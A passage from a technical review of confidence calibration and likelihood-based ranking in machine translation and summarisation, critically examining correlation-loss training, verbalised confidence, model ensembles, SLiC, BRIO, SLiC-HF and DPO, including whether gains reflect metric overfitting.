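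Wu and colleagues present their method as a way to stop wide beams from lowering translation quality. After training, beam search with a width of 5 did about as well as sampling 100 translations and keeping the one CometKiwi-XXL scored highest. But they did not test much wider beams, such as the width of 200 at which Ott and colleagues saw BLEU collapse, so it is still unknown whether the method prevents that loss.

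### Training scores and test metrics that are closely related

CometKiwi-XXL supplied the training scores, and the test metrics were XCOMET, COMET and other versions of CometKiwi. If these metrics miss the same errors, a model could learn to score well on all of them without translating any better.

Wu and colleagues reply with a test that uses each of three metrics in turn as the training score. The table shows the average change for Mistral-7B compared with the official release.

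| Change in | Trained on COMET | Trained on XCOMET | Trained on CometKiwi-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| XCOMET | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

Every metric improved, regardless of which one supplied the training scores. COMET rose least when the model was trained on COMET scores, which is the opposite of what gaming the metric would produce. But CometKiwi-XXL rose by at least 1.1 points more when it supplied the training scores than when another metric did, and gaming may explain part of that extra gain.

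The three metrics are not independent, which weakens this reply. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, argue that neural metrics share biases because their developers use similar data and architectures. When they used COMET to choose among 20 English–Chinese translations, COMET rose from 87.2 to 88.4 and XCOMET from 87.3 to 88.0, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. At WMT24, a system that used COMET this way ranked first in every language pair by automatic metrics, but not by human evaluation.

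Wu and colleagues report no BLEU scores or other measures of word overlap. They also used XCOMET to decide which version of each model to keep, so it was not a fully independent test metric even when the training scores came from CometKiwi-XXL. To show that the gains matter, they cite an estimate that a difference of 0.94 COMET points between two systems predicts which one people prefer with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Pombal and colleagues warn that such accuracy estimates are probably too high once a metric has influenced the output. They expect less distortion when the metric is used in training than when it is used to choose the final translation, but they did not test correlation training.

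The human evaluation is a better answer to the objection. For each language, bilingual speakers used a scale of 0 to 6 to rate 200 translations from the official Mistral-7B release and 200 from the retrained model, without knowing which model had produced each one. For Chinese, the average rose from 4.77 to 5.49, and the retrained model's translation was better in 106 cases and worse in 32. For Russian, the average rose from 4.79 to 5.21, with 93 better and 44 worse. However, of the 67 Chinese translations that had earned full marks, 23 were rated lower after retraining.

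These ratings suggest that gaming the metrics does not explain the whole improvement. They do not show whether the correlation loss beats CPO, because the raters saw no CPO translations. Both methods trained on CometKiwi-XXL scores, but the correlation loss uses them more fully, so it could inflate related metrics more.

The risk remains with newer systems. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the system that ranked first on automatic metrics in all but one language pair did considerably worse than the top systems in human evaluation.

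### Likelihood as an estimate of translation quality

If likelihood follows quality, a translation model can also grade translations. Wu and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 segments per language pair from WMT22. Expert translators had rated these segments by marking errors. Wu and colleagues ranked the segments by average log-likelihood per token and compared this ranking with the experts' using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on ranks.

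For English–German, fine-tuning a 7B Tower model on increasing numbers of the best candidates raised the correlation from about 0.515 to 0.54. Using a larger model made little difference. Training with the correlation loss raised the correlation much further, and the 13B model scored higher than the 2022 version of CometKiwi, which is older than the CometKiwi-XXL model that supplied the training scores. All the correlations were between 0.49 and 0.59, so even the best ranking agreed only moderately with the experts.

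The loss compares translations of the same sentence, whereas this test ranks translations of different sentences, so the skill carried over to a harder task. Wu and colleagues stress that their model learned it without human-annotated data. Their own training step used none, but human ratings influenced the model indirectly through CometKiwi.

*UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task* (Wu and Monz, 2025), a follow-up by two of the researchers, reports a serious limitation of likelihood, which gives much higher scores to the model's own translations than to those of other systems. The earlier test missed this because it contained no translations by the model under test. Beam search picks a translation because its likelihood is high, so likelihood cannot serve as an independent check on the result, and a bad mistake that the model makes with high probability still gets a good score.

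The quality scores used for training can also be wrong, and a model trained to follow them will learn their errors. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics on deliberately difficult texts. For single segments, older metrics that compare the output with a reference outranked the trained metrics that had led in recent years.

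### Why a high correlation does not calibrate probabilities

The correlation loss produces ranking calibration, not probability calibration. Even with a perfect correlation, a probability of 0.8 does not mean that 80 per cent of such translations are correct. For example, halving every average log-likelihood raises a per-token probability of 0.64 to 0.8 without changing the correlation.

The difference is clearer with multiple-choice questions. Suppose the right answer scores 100 and the three wrong ones score 0, and a model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.28 and the others 0.24 each. The correlation between probability and score is 1 and the model always picks the right answer, but its confidence is only 0.28, so its ECE is 72 per cent. If it gave the right answer 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the correlation would be the same but the ECE would be 3 per cent.

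Wu and colleagues measure correlations, not ECE. Turning their model's likelihoods into probabilities that a translation is right would require deciding which translations count as acceptable, labelling a sample, and fitting a correction such as Platt scaling.

### Asking a model how confident it is

Users of commercial models often cannot see token probabilities, but they can ask a model how sure it is. In June 2026, Marashian and colleagues tested this on the same Llama3-70B and Aya23 translations whose token probabilities they had measured. The translations were from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian, with 534 test items per language, and human annotators had marked the errors.

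Marashian and colleagues used a separate prompt to show the model its translation, without telling it that the translation was its own. They tried five ways of asking about uncertainty. One requested a list of doubtful passages, and the other four requested a rating of each word or each token, either as a number from 0 to 1 or as one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". They compared the answers with token probability and the entropy, or spread, of the next-token probabilities.

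The table gives averages over the five languages. F1 measures how well each method finds wrong tokens. It combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that the method flags, and a perfect score is 1.

| Confidence from | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama3-70B | ECE (%), Aya23 | ECE (%), Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 15 | 10 |
| Entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 6 | 5 |
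| List of doubtful passages | 0.12 | 0.14 | 31 | 33 |
| Number per word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 26 | 24 |
| Label per word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 12 | 9 |
| Number per token | 0.12 | 0.14 | 48 | 23 |
| Label per token | 0.12 | 0.11 | 25 | 9 |
| Random guessing | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |

No method found errors well. Asking the model to identify errors worked somewhat better than using its token probabilities for Llama3-70B, but not for Aya23. The task is hard partly because people disagree about what counts as an error. On another dataset, *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) reports an average F1 of 0.39 for human editors, 0.28 for token probability and 0.23 for random guessing.

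Entropy had the lowest ECE, but a low ECE here is weak evidence that a method can detect errors. The scores for random guessing imply that only about 4 to 6 per cent of tokens were wrong, so a constant confidence of 95 per cent would have had an average ECE of about 3 per cent, lower than any method in the table, without identifying any errors.

Labels gave a lower ECE than numbers, which Marashian and colleagues link to language models' generally poor calibration with numbers. The wording of the prompts could also explain the difference. Under the number prompts, the model had to look for any deviation, including phrases it could have translated "more precisely or naturally". The label prompts covered only errors or correctness, which is closer to what the annotators marked. A stricter standard would lower the model's stated confidence even if its judgement were the same.

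Llama3-70B's stated confidence was mostly too low, whereas Michael and colleagues found that models answering multiple-choice questions were mostly overconfident. The models also used few of the values on the numerical scale. They gave only multiples of 0.1, and about 97 per cent of Aya23's ratings of words were multiples of 0.2.

Stated confidence had almost no relation to the models' internal probabilities. Across all the ways of asking for confidence and both internal measures, the highest average rank correlation was 0.17. In one example, a model translating a sentence into Russian wrote that fields were irrigated instead of ploughed. The first token of its translation was correct but had a probability of only 0.09. The first token of the wrong verb had a probability of 0.17, but the remaining three had probabilities of about 0.9 because they only completed the word. When asked for its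 confidence, the model gave the whole verb the lowest label and the other words the highest.

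## Averaging several models' predictions in summarisation

Averaging the predictions of several models changes their probabilities without any quality scores or extra labelled data. At each step, every model computes its probabilities for the next token, and the program takes the mean:

p̄(y_t | y_<t, x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(y_t | y_<t, x)

Here M is the number of models, x is the article and y_<t is the summary so far. If three models give the word "arrested" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7. Beam search then uses the averages to generate a single summary.

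In *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization* (2023), Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues tested averaging on T5 base, a Google model with 220 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They fine-tuned it on XSUM (BBC articles with one-sentence summaries), CNN/DailyMail (news articles with summaries of three or four sentences that reuse much of the original wording) and Reddit posts summarised by their authors.

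### The methods

A deep ensemble is a set of models trained separately with different random seeds. Zablotskaia and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten models, which takes ten times as much compute as a single model, both to train and to use. The members of an ensemble usually start from different random weights, but these all started from the same pretrained T5, so they may have been more alike than usual.

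Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and this method also keeps it on when the model generates summaries, so each pass gives a slightly different prediction. Zablotskaia and colleagues averaged ten passes with a dropout rate of 0.1.

The members of a batch ensemble share one weight matrix W, and each multiplies it, entry by entry, by a small adjustment of its own:

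W_m = W ∘ (r_m s_mᵀ)

Each member adds only the two vectors r_m and s_m, so the method needs little extra memory. Zablotskaia and colleagues used five members and applied the adjustment only in the last block of the network.

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces a single model's final layer with an approximation to a Gaussian process, rather than averaging separate models. This gives each logit a variance as well as a value. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, explain that the rest of the network keeps unfamiliar inputs far from the training data, so the variance is larger for them. The usual correction divides a logit z with variance σ² by √(1 + λσ²), which lowers confidence where the variance is high. The researchers tested SNGP alone, with dropout and in a deep ensemble.

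### What averaging does for classifiers

Ensembles and dropout have a good record with image classifiers. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested classifiers on distorted pictures, where single models become badly overconfident. On CIFAR-10, the median ECE was 12.7 per cent for a single model, 3.7 per cent for a ten-model ensemble and 3.4 per cent with dropout. Five models gave most of the ensemble's benefit.

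*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports expected calibration errors on undistorted CIFAR-10 images of 3.4 per cent for a single model, 2.1 with dropout, 0.7 for a deep ensemble and 3.2 for a batch ensemble. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the batch ensemble's members made almost identical predictions, so averaging them changed little.

Averaging lowers confidence whether or not the models are overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, show this for yes-or-no predictions with a score, DC, that is positive for an overconfident model, negative for an underconfident one and zero for a calibrated one. For K models with equal weight,

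DC(average) = (1/K) Σᵢ DC(pᵢ) − (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²]

The last term grows with disagreement, so the average of calibrated models that disagree is underconfident. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two calibrated forecasters, who err independently, always give either a 90 or a 10 per cent chance of rain. When both say 90, it rains on nearly 99 per cent of days, but their average is still 90. They disagree on 18 per cent of days, by 0.8 each time, so the DC of the average is −½ × 0.18 × 0.64, or about −0.06.

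Rahaman and Thiery found the same effect on CIFAR-100. Averaging overconfident networks lowered ECE from 9.8 to 5.9 per cent, but when they first calibrated each network with its own temperature, averaging raised it from 2.1 to 13.2 per cent. Averaging first and then fitting one temperature gave an ECE of 3.4 per cent. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) also reports ensembles in El Niño forecasting with a higher ECE than almost all of their members.

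### Summary quality

The table gives averages over the three summarisation datasets, with ECE in per cent.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | ECE, whole summaries | ECE, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 36.05 | 15.56 | 31.20 | 0.110 | 60.5 |
| SNGP | 36.21 | 15.62 | 31.27 | 0.171 | 63.1 |
| Dropout | 35.09 | 15.18 | 30.45 | 0.042 | 47.6 |
| SNGP with dropout | 35.66 | 15.41 | 30.85 | 0.039 | 48.9 |
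| Batch ensemble | 35.26 | 15.51 | 31.12 | 0.124 | 63.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 36.45 | 15.94 | 31.55 | 0.088 | 60.6 |
| SNGP deep ensemble | 36.90 | 16.20 | 30.88 | 0.070 | 60.5 |

(The paper prints 19.81 as the deep ensemble's average ROUGE-2, but the scores for the three datasets average 15.94.)

Only three of the six methods raised average ROUGE-1, although Zablotskaia and colleagues report that the methods consistently improved ROUGE. Dropout lowered the score on every dataset, most of all on Reddit, where it fell from 26.1 to 24.3. The batch ensemble scored even lower on Reddit, at 23.4, but gained slightly on XSUM. Most of the results come from a single run, so differences of a tenth of a point may be due to chance.

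### Why whole-summary ECE is close to zero

An ECE of 0.11 per cent is almost uninformative here, because the probability of a whole summary and the chance of an exact match with the reference are both close to zero. If no summary matches its reference, ECE equals the average probability of a summary. The same ECE would be outstanding for a classifier.

Any method that lowers token probabilities therefore appears to improve calibration. In summaries of 20 tokens, reducing each token's probability from 0.8 to 0.75 would cut ECE from 1.2 to 0.3 per cent, even if the wording stayed the same. The fall from 0.110 to 0.042 with dropout may be due entirely to this effect. Longer summaries have the same effect. The single model's ECE was 0.270 per cent on XSUM's single-sentence summaries and 0.028 per cent on the longer CNN/DailyMail summaries.

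### Why token ECE is so high

The single model's token-level ECE was 58.9 per cent on XSUM, 76.9 per cent on CNN/DailyMail and 45.6 per cent on Reddit. Wang and colleagues, who also had their model generate each token from its own previous output, measured only about 16 per cent in translation. They aligned each output with its reference before checking the tokens, whereas Zablotskaia and colleagues do not explain how they paired generated tokens with reference tokens.

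The way a model's words are paired with the reference's can determine whether the model appears overconfident or underconfident. Suppose the reference is "Police have arrested a man in Leeds" and the model writes "Police arrested a man in Leeds", with a confidence of 0.8 in every word. Compared position by position, only "Police" is correct, so accuracy is one in six and the model looks overconfident by 63 percentage points. After alignment, all six words are correct and the model is underconfident by 20 percentage points.

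The CNN/DailyMail figures suggest that the researchers did compare tokens by position. If the model was overconfident by 77 points on average, at most 23 per cent of its tokens can have counted as correct. Yet its ROUGE-1 score was 41, meaning that roughly 41 per cent of the words overlapped with the reference, so the rule for matching tokens must have been much stricter than shared wording.

Such a rule favours methods that lower confidence, even if they make a model underconfident about good words. Dropout's reduction from 60.5 to 47.6 per cent is therefore weak evidence of better calibration. The deep ensemble left token ECE unchanged, although deep ensembles have a large effect on image classifiers. This may be because its members shared a starting point, but the paper does not report how much they disagreed.

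Zablotskaia and colleagues also conclude that SNGP helps reduce ECE, because the combinations with the lowest whole-summary ECE include it. But on its own, SNGP raised both token and whole-summary ECE on all three datasets. Adding it to dropout slightly raised average token ECE. Adding it to the deep ensemble lowered whole-summary ECE on XSUM but raised it on the other two datasets.

The settings may be one reason. The best λ was 10⁻⁴ for XSUM and 10⁻⁶ for the other datasets. With a variance of 1, a λ of 10⁻⁴ divides a logit by 1.00005, so unless the variances were very large, the correction hardly changed the model's confidence. By contrast, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which introduced SNGP, reports calibration competitive with a deep ensemble's when classifying images and users' requests.

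### Withholding doubtful summaries

Selective generation avoids the problem of exact matches because it requires only a ranking of the summaries. Zablotskaia and colleagues ranked summaries of different articles by length-normalised log-probability, withheld the lowest-ranked share and computed the average ROUGE of the rest. If the ranking is useful, this average rises as they withhold more summaries.

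Among the methods that need only one trained model, SNGP with dropout generally had the best curve on CNN/DailyMail. On XSUM and Reddit it led only after withholding more than 60 per cent of summaries. The deep ensembles did better than the single-model methods on XSUM and Reddit, but not on CNN/DailyMail.

The researchers suggest that a single model was already relatively well calibrated on CNN/DailyMail, so averaging made the predictions underconfident. That is hard to reconcile with their token ECE, which was highest on this dataset. Underconfidence also would not necessarily harm selective generation, since lowering every score without changing the order leaves the curve the same.

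A curve can also be higher because the summaries themselves were better. AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good summary ranks above a randomly chosen bad one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. In the table, a good summary is one with a ROUGE-1 score above 40.

| Method | XSUM | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 73.2 | 60.4 | 60.3 |
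| SNGP | 74.3 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| Dropout | 75.1 | 62.3 | 70.0 |
| SNGP with dropout | 75.1 | 62.1 | 67.6 |
| Batch ensemble | 73.3 | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 73.9 | 60.0 | 64.1 |
| SNGP deep ensemble | 75.2 | 59.3 | 63.7 |

Dropout was the best method for ranking Reddit summaries, even though it made them worse on average. But that advantage depends on the quality measure. With a threshold on ROUGE-2, dropout raised AUROC on Reddit only from 59.9 to 61.3. The gains on news were small for every method. Similarly, in the image classification benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a single model was highly competitive with ensembles when it could decline to classify some pictures.

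ROUGE is a doubtful guide to which summaries to withhold, because a summary can share most of its words with the reference and still get a fact wrong. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 uncertainty methods using 31 quality measures and found that the best method changed with the measure. Its score is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random. When Llama 2 summarised emails, sequence likelihood scored 0.21 against ROUGE-L but −0.13 against SummaC, which checks for unsupported content. Against human ratings, the methods tested often did no better than a random ranking.

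### Summaries by larger language models

More recent work mostly looks for factual errors instead of differences from a reference. It also has a newer form of ensemble, made of models from different developers. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the texts that such models write, so they need no access to token probabilities. They calculate

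- self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among a model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the ensemble's

If a model's summaries have a similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.60 to the ensemble's, its self-disagreement is 0.05 and its total uncertainty is 0.40. The difference of 0.35 can be a sign that the model makes the same mistake in every summary.

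Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including XSUM. Using two answers from each of the five models generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than using ten answers from one model. Disagreement between models was most informative on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions. Summarisation fits that description poorly, because two accurate summaries may select different facts.

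*ActMap* (Dardini and Calegari, 2026) tested three models of similar size on CNN/DailyMail. A summary counted as correct only if a checking model found support in the article for every sentence. Semantic entropy, which samples ten outputs and measures how much their meanings vary, performed at chance level, with an AUROC of 0.51 for Qwen3-8B and 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B. The method groups whole texts by meaning, which works badly for long outputs. Qwen3-8B's token probabilities did little better, with an AUROC of 0.58.

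Their own detector, a small network trained on labelled examples of the language model's internal activity, reached 0.71 for Qwen3-8B and 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B. Its ECE stayed below 5 per cent for all three models. But the test sets contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect summaries, so a constant confidence of 0.5 would have had an ECE of zero. For Qwen3-8B, a score based on token probabilities had a lower ECE than the detector (2.8 against 3.3 per cent), although it ranked the summaries much less accurately.

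The detector's probabilities would also need adjusting for ordinary use, where errors are less common than in the balanced test. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports unfaithful content in 17 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's CNN/DailyMail summaries. At that rate, a confidence of 0.5 that a summary is faithful would become 0.83 after adjustment.

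Withholding a whole summary is wasteful if only one clause is wrong. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes replacing uncertain details in long texts with less specific ones, so that the reader still gets an answer.

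## Training a summariser to rank its candidates by quality

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), introduced by Zhao, Khalman and colleagues in 2022, continues a summariser's training on its own candidate summaries so that it assigns higher likelihoods to the better ones. Unlike averaging several models' predictions, this teaches a model which summaries are good. Closely related loss functions have since become a standard way to train chatbots on human preferences.

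### What a single reference leaves out

Suppose an article's only reference summary is "Police arrested a man in Leeds after a fire". The model might also write the accurate "Leeds police hold man over fire" or the inaccurate "Firefighters arrested a man in Leeds". Neither is in the training data, so ordinary training never compares them, and the model can only generalise from other articles. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, point out that a model with zero loss would give every summary except the reference zero probability, so good and bad candidates would tie.

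On CNN/DailyMail, BART, a pretrained summariser, was only slightly better than guessing at ranking its best and worst candidates for each article, as measured by ROUGE. It gave the better candidate the higher probability 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, even though the two groups had very different average ROUGE-1 scores of 54.0 and 33.5.

### The SLiC procedure

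SLiC starts with a summariser that has already trained on references, and adds four steps:

1. The model writes several candidates for each training article, usually 15, by beam search.
2. A similarity function compares each candidate with the reference. It uses the model's internal state at each token, which reflects the article and the preceding words as well as the token itself. It matches spans of one, two, four and eight tokens in each text with the most similar spans in the other.
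3. The training program draws pairs of candidates and applies a ranking loss to their log-likelihoods.
4. A second loss term keeps the model's token probabilities on the reference close to those it started with.

The ranking loss is

loss = max(0, margin − log P(better | x) + log P(worse | x))

where x is the article. Suppose the better summary has a log-likelihood of −12, the worse one has −10, and the margin is 1. The loss is 1 + 12 − 10 = 3. Training then raises the likelihood of the better summary and lowers that of the worse one. Once they reach, say, −10.5 and −11.5, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect.

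The ranking loss requires the better candidate's log-likelihood to exceed the worse one's by a fixed margin, regardless of how much they differ in quality. The correlation loss for translation instead rewards gaps in log-likelihood proportional to the gaps in quality.

BRIO, SLiC's near predecessor, also trains on ranked candidates. It orders them by ROUGE and trains the model to give better candidates higher length-normalised log-likelihoods, with a larger margin between candidates further apart in the ranking. Comparing candidates also helped BRIO avoid copying a flaw in the references. In CNN/DailyMail, 331 of the 11,490 test references contain the phrase "click here", left over from web pages. BART reproduced the phrase in 96 summaries, while BRIO never used it, probably because candidates containing it rarely scored well.

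BRIO still needs the ordinary training loss, because a model trained with the ranking loss alone could choose among finished summaries but could no longer write them. SLiC depends less on its fourth step and kept about 85 per cent of its improvement when that step was removed.

### Which choices mattered

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues compared versions of SLiC on a 500-million-parameter PEGASUS model. They used CNN/DailyMail, XSUM, Reddit posts and SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table gives the relative improvement in overall ROUGE, which combines three ROUGE scores over the four datasets. Other settings differ between the three groups, so only results within a group are comparable.

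| Choice | Option | Improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Ranking, fixed margin | 4.27 |
| | Ranking, margin proportional to similarity gap | 3.63 |
| | Ranking of the whole list, as in BRIO | 3.49 |
| | Expected similarity to the reference | 3.47 |
| Similarity function | ROUGE | 3.26 |
| | Model's internal state | 3.20 |
| | Token representations without context | 1.64 |
| Source of candidates | Beam search | 3.70 |
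| | Random sampling from likely tokens | 3.51 |
| | Beam search with enforced variety | 3.26 |

An improvement of 4.27 per cent on an overall score of 32.2 is about 1.4 points. The fixed-margin loss did slightly better than the other losses, even though it ignores how much better one candidate is than another. Ranking candidates by ROUGE worked almost no better than ranking them by the model's internal state, so the improvement does not depend on training directly on the test metric, though both methods reward similarity to the reference.

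### Length, repetition and wide beams

SLiC also made length normalisation almost unnecessary. This table compares models with and without each technique, and gives the share of Reddit summaries that immediately repeat a word or phrase.

| SLiC | Length normalisation | Change in overall ROUGE (%) | Repetition on Reddit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −5.15 | 0.26 |
| No | Yes | 0 (baseline) | 0.90 |
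| Yes | No | +3.31 | 0.03 |
| Yes | Yes | +3.42 | 0.12 |

Without SLiC, turning off length normalisation did the most harm on CNN/DailyMail, which has long summaries. ROUGE-1 there fell from 44.7 to 39.4. SLiC probably avoids this drop because its training compares total log-likelihoods, so the model has to learn to score a good long summary above a poor short one even though the long one has more tokens.

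Applying SLiC and removing length normalisation together reduced repetition from 0.90 to 0.03 per cent. SLiC alone reduced repetition from 0.90 to 0.12 per cent with normalisation, and from 0.26 to 0.03 per cent without it. The Reddit validation set has about 4,000 posts, so 0.03 per cent is roughly one summary.

Wider beams did much less harm after SLiC. On Reddit, widening the beam from 1 to 20 lowered the original model's ROUGE-1 from 27.8 to 24.1, while the SLiC model scored 30.0 at both widths. The SLiC model's score peaked at 30.3 with a beam of 10, although Zhao, Khalman and colleagues describe the SLiC models as improving steadily with more candidates.

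When the beam widened from 4 to 100 on CNN/DailyMail, BART's ROUGE-1 fell from 44.3 to 42.8, while BRIO's rose from 47.8 to 48.2. This is good evidence that poor ranking causes much of the quality loss from wide beams in summarisation.

In the final tests, SLiC raised the ROUGE-1 score of a two-billion-parameter PEGASUS model from 44.31 to 47.97 on CNN/DailyMail and from 28.73 to 32.03 on Reddit, but only from 49.57 to 49.77 on XSUM. The SLiC models used a beam size of 10 and the original models used 5. This difference probably explains little of the gain on CNN/DailyMail, because the same change in beam size moved the ROUGE-1 scores of the 500-million-parameter models on that dataset by at most 0.2 points.

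Better ranking could also make up for a model's smaller size, though not on every dataset. On CNN/DailyMail with a beam of 5, a 200-million-parameter SLiC model scored 46.2, ahead of the original two-billion-parameter model's 45.4. On XSUM, even a 500-million-parameter SLiC model scored 47.9, below the larger original's 48.9.

### Better ranking is not calibrated confidence

Despite the method's name, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues do not measure ECE. They also do not report a correlation between likelihood and quality, so their evidence for better ranking is indirect and consists of higher ROUGE scores and less harm from wide beams. Their results cannot show whether SLiC improves probability calibration, and they cannot be compared with the ECE figures for multiple-choice questions.

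The ranking loss gives no reason to expect calibrated probabilities. Suppose it trained a model on questions with four options, until the right answer led each of the others by exactly the margin. The model's confidence would then be

confidence = 1 / (1 + 3 × e^(−margin))

The model's confidence depends on the margin, not on its accuracy. It is 0.48 for a margin of 1 and 0.9999 for a margin of 10, the margin in SLiC's final tests. If the model kept the same confidence on new questions and answered 70 per cent of them correctly, it would be underconfident by 22 points with the smaller margin and overconfident by 30 with the larger one.

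Liu, Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of calibration. BRIO's training raised how often the model ranked the best candidate above the worst from 54.8 to 79.6 per cent. The rank correlation between likelihood and ROUGE, measured on each model's own candidates, rose from 0.05 to 0.18, which is still weak. To measure token-level ECE, they aligned each summary with its reference using translation error rate, as Wang and colleagues had done in translation. All figures in the table are percentages.

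| Dataset | Model | ECE | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | BART | 41.0 | 37.1 | 73.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail | BRIO | 27.2 | 42.7 | 66.5 |
| XSUM | PEGASUS | 23.7 | 46.9 | 69.9 |
| XSUM | BRIO | 14.2 | 47.4 | 58.8 |

On XSUM, accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the improvement in ECE came from lower confidence. Temperature scaling might have achieved the same improvement, but the study does not include that comparison.

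BART's ECE on CNN/DailyMail is about half what Zablotskaia and colleagues reported for T5. The models differ, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that the T5 study compared tokens by position.

### Replacing the reference with human preferences

Ranking by similarity to a reference cannot reward a summary for being better than the reference. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) therefore ranked summaries by human preference and kept the same loss, with a margin of 1. It used 64,000 human judgements, each comparing two summaries that other models had written of a Reddit post.

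The direct version of SLiC-HF applies the loss to those pairs as they are. The tournament version first trains an 11-billion-parameter model to predict which of two summaries people prefer. This ranking model matched people's preferences on 73 per cent of held-out pairs. It then selects the winners in a knockout tournament among eight summaries generated by the model being trained, and each of the seven matches supplies a pair for the loss.

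The table gives results for a summariser with 770 million parameters. The win rate is how often the ranking model placed the summariser's summary above the reference.

| Training | Win rate (%) | Average words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 45.0 | 23.6 | 35.1 |
| Further training on the best of eight candidates | 65.4 | 28.3 | 35.4 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 82.9 | 41.0 | 33.8 |
| SLiC-HF, tournament | 86.2 | 38.0 | 34.5 |

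Training on the winners alone gave about half the improvement of the tournament version, so the losing summaries were useful too. But the ranking model both selected the training pairs and scored the results, which favours the tournament version. The ranking model also helped the direct version, whose summaries kept getting longer during training, by determining when to stop.

As a more independent check, human raters compared four summaries for each of 100 posts. They chose the tournament version as best for 73 per cent of posts and the reference for 13 per cent. They also preferred the tournament version among summaries of similar length, so length does not explain the whole result.

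In another comparison, raters preferred SLiC-HF to a six-billion-parameter model trained by RLHF for 66 per cent of posts. SLiC-HF's summaries were slightly longer, and at similar lengths the two models did about equally well. SLiC-HF needed a quarter as much memory for model weights during training as RLHF, because it does not have to run the reward model and other auxiliary models at the same time.

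### The link to direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reached a similar loss by a different route. RLHF looks for a model that earns a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. The best such model has the form

P(y | x) = P_start(y | x) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z(x)

where P_start is a frozen copy of the starting model and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is impractical to compute, because it sums over every possible response.

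Rearranging the formula expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

reward(y) = β × log [P(y | x) / P_start(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

Both responses in a pair share the same Z(x), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can therefore train on pairs without a separate reward model:

loss = −log σ(reward(better) − reward(worse))

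where σ is the logistic function. Consider again the summaries with log-likelihoods of −12 and −10, with β = 0.1. At the start, the reward difference is zero and the loss is 0.69, whichever summary is more probable. If training moves the log-likelihoods to −11.5 and −11, the better summary has gained 0.5 and the worse one has lost 1. The reward difference is 0.15 and the loss falls to 0.62, but the worse summary is still more probable. SLiC's loss for the same pair would be 1.5, because SLiC compares the likelihoods themselves.

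Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, describe DPO as logistic regression on preference pairs and SLiC as almost a support vector machine, a classifier that stops adjusting once examples clear a margin. They tested both losses and a version of SLiC's loss that measures likelihoods relative to the starting model. The table gives win rates (%) against the target text, as judged by a large language model. "Own pairs" are responses sampled from the starting model and ranked by a reward model.

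| Loss | Summaries, human pairs | Summaries, own pairs | Dialogue, human pairs | Dialogue, own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC | 60.5 | 67.3 | 15.7 | 30.7 |
| SLiC, relative to starting model | 66.6 | 68.5 | 22.9 | 36.0 |
| DPO | 67.7 | 69.0 | 24.0 | 39.6 |

DPO's advantage came mostly from measuring likelihoods relative to the starting model, and less from the shape of its loss. In dialogue, the source of the preference pairs mattered more than either factor. Human raters agreed with these results for dialogue but not for summaries, where they preferred DPO trained on human pairs to DPO trained on the model's own pairs.

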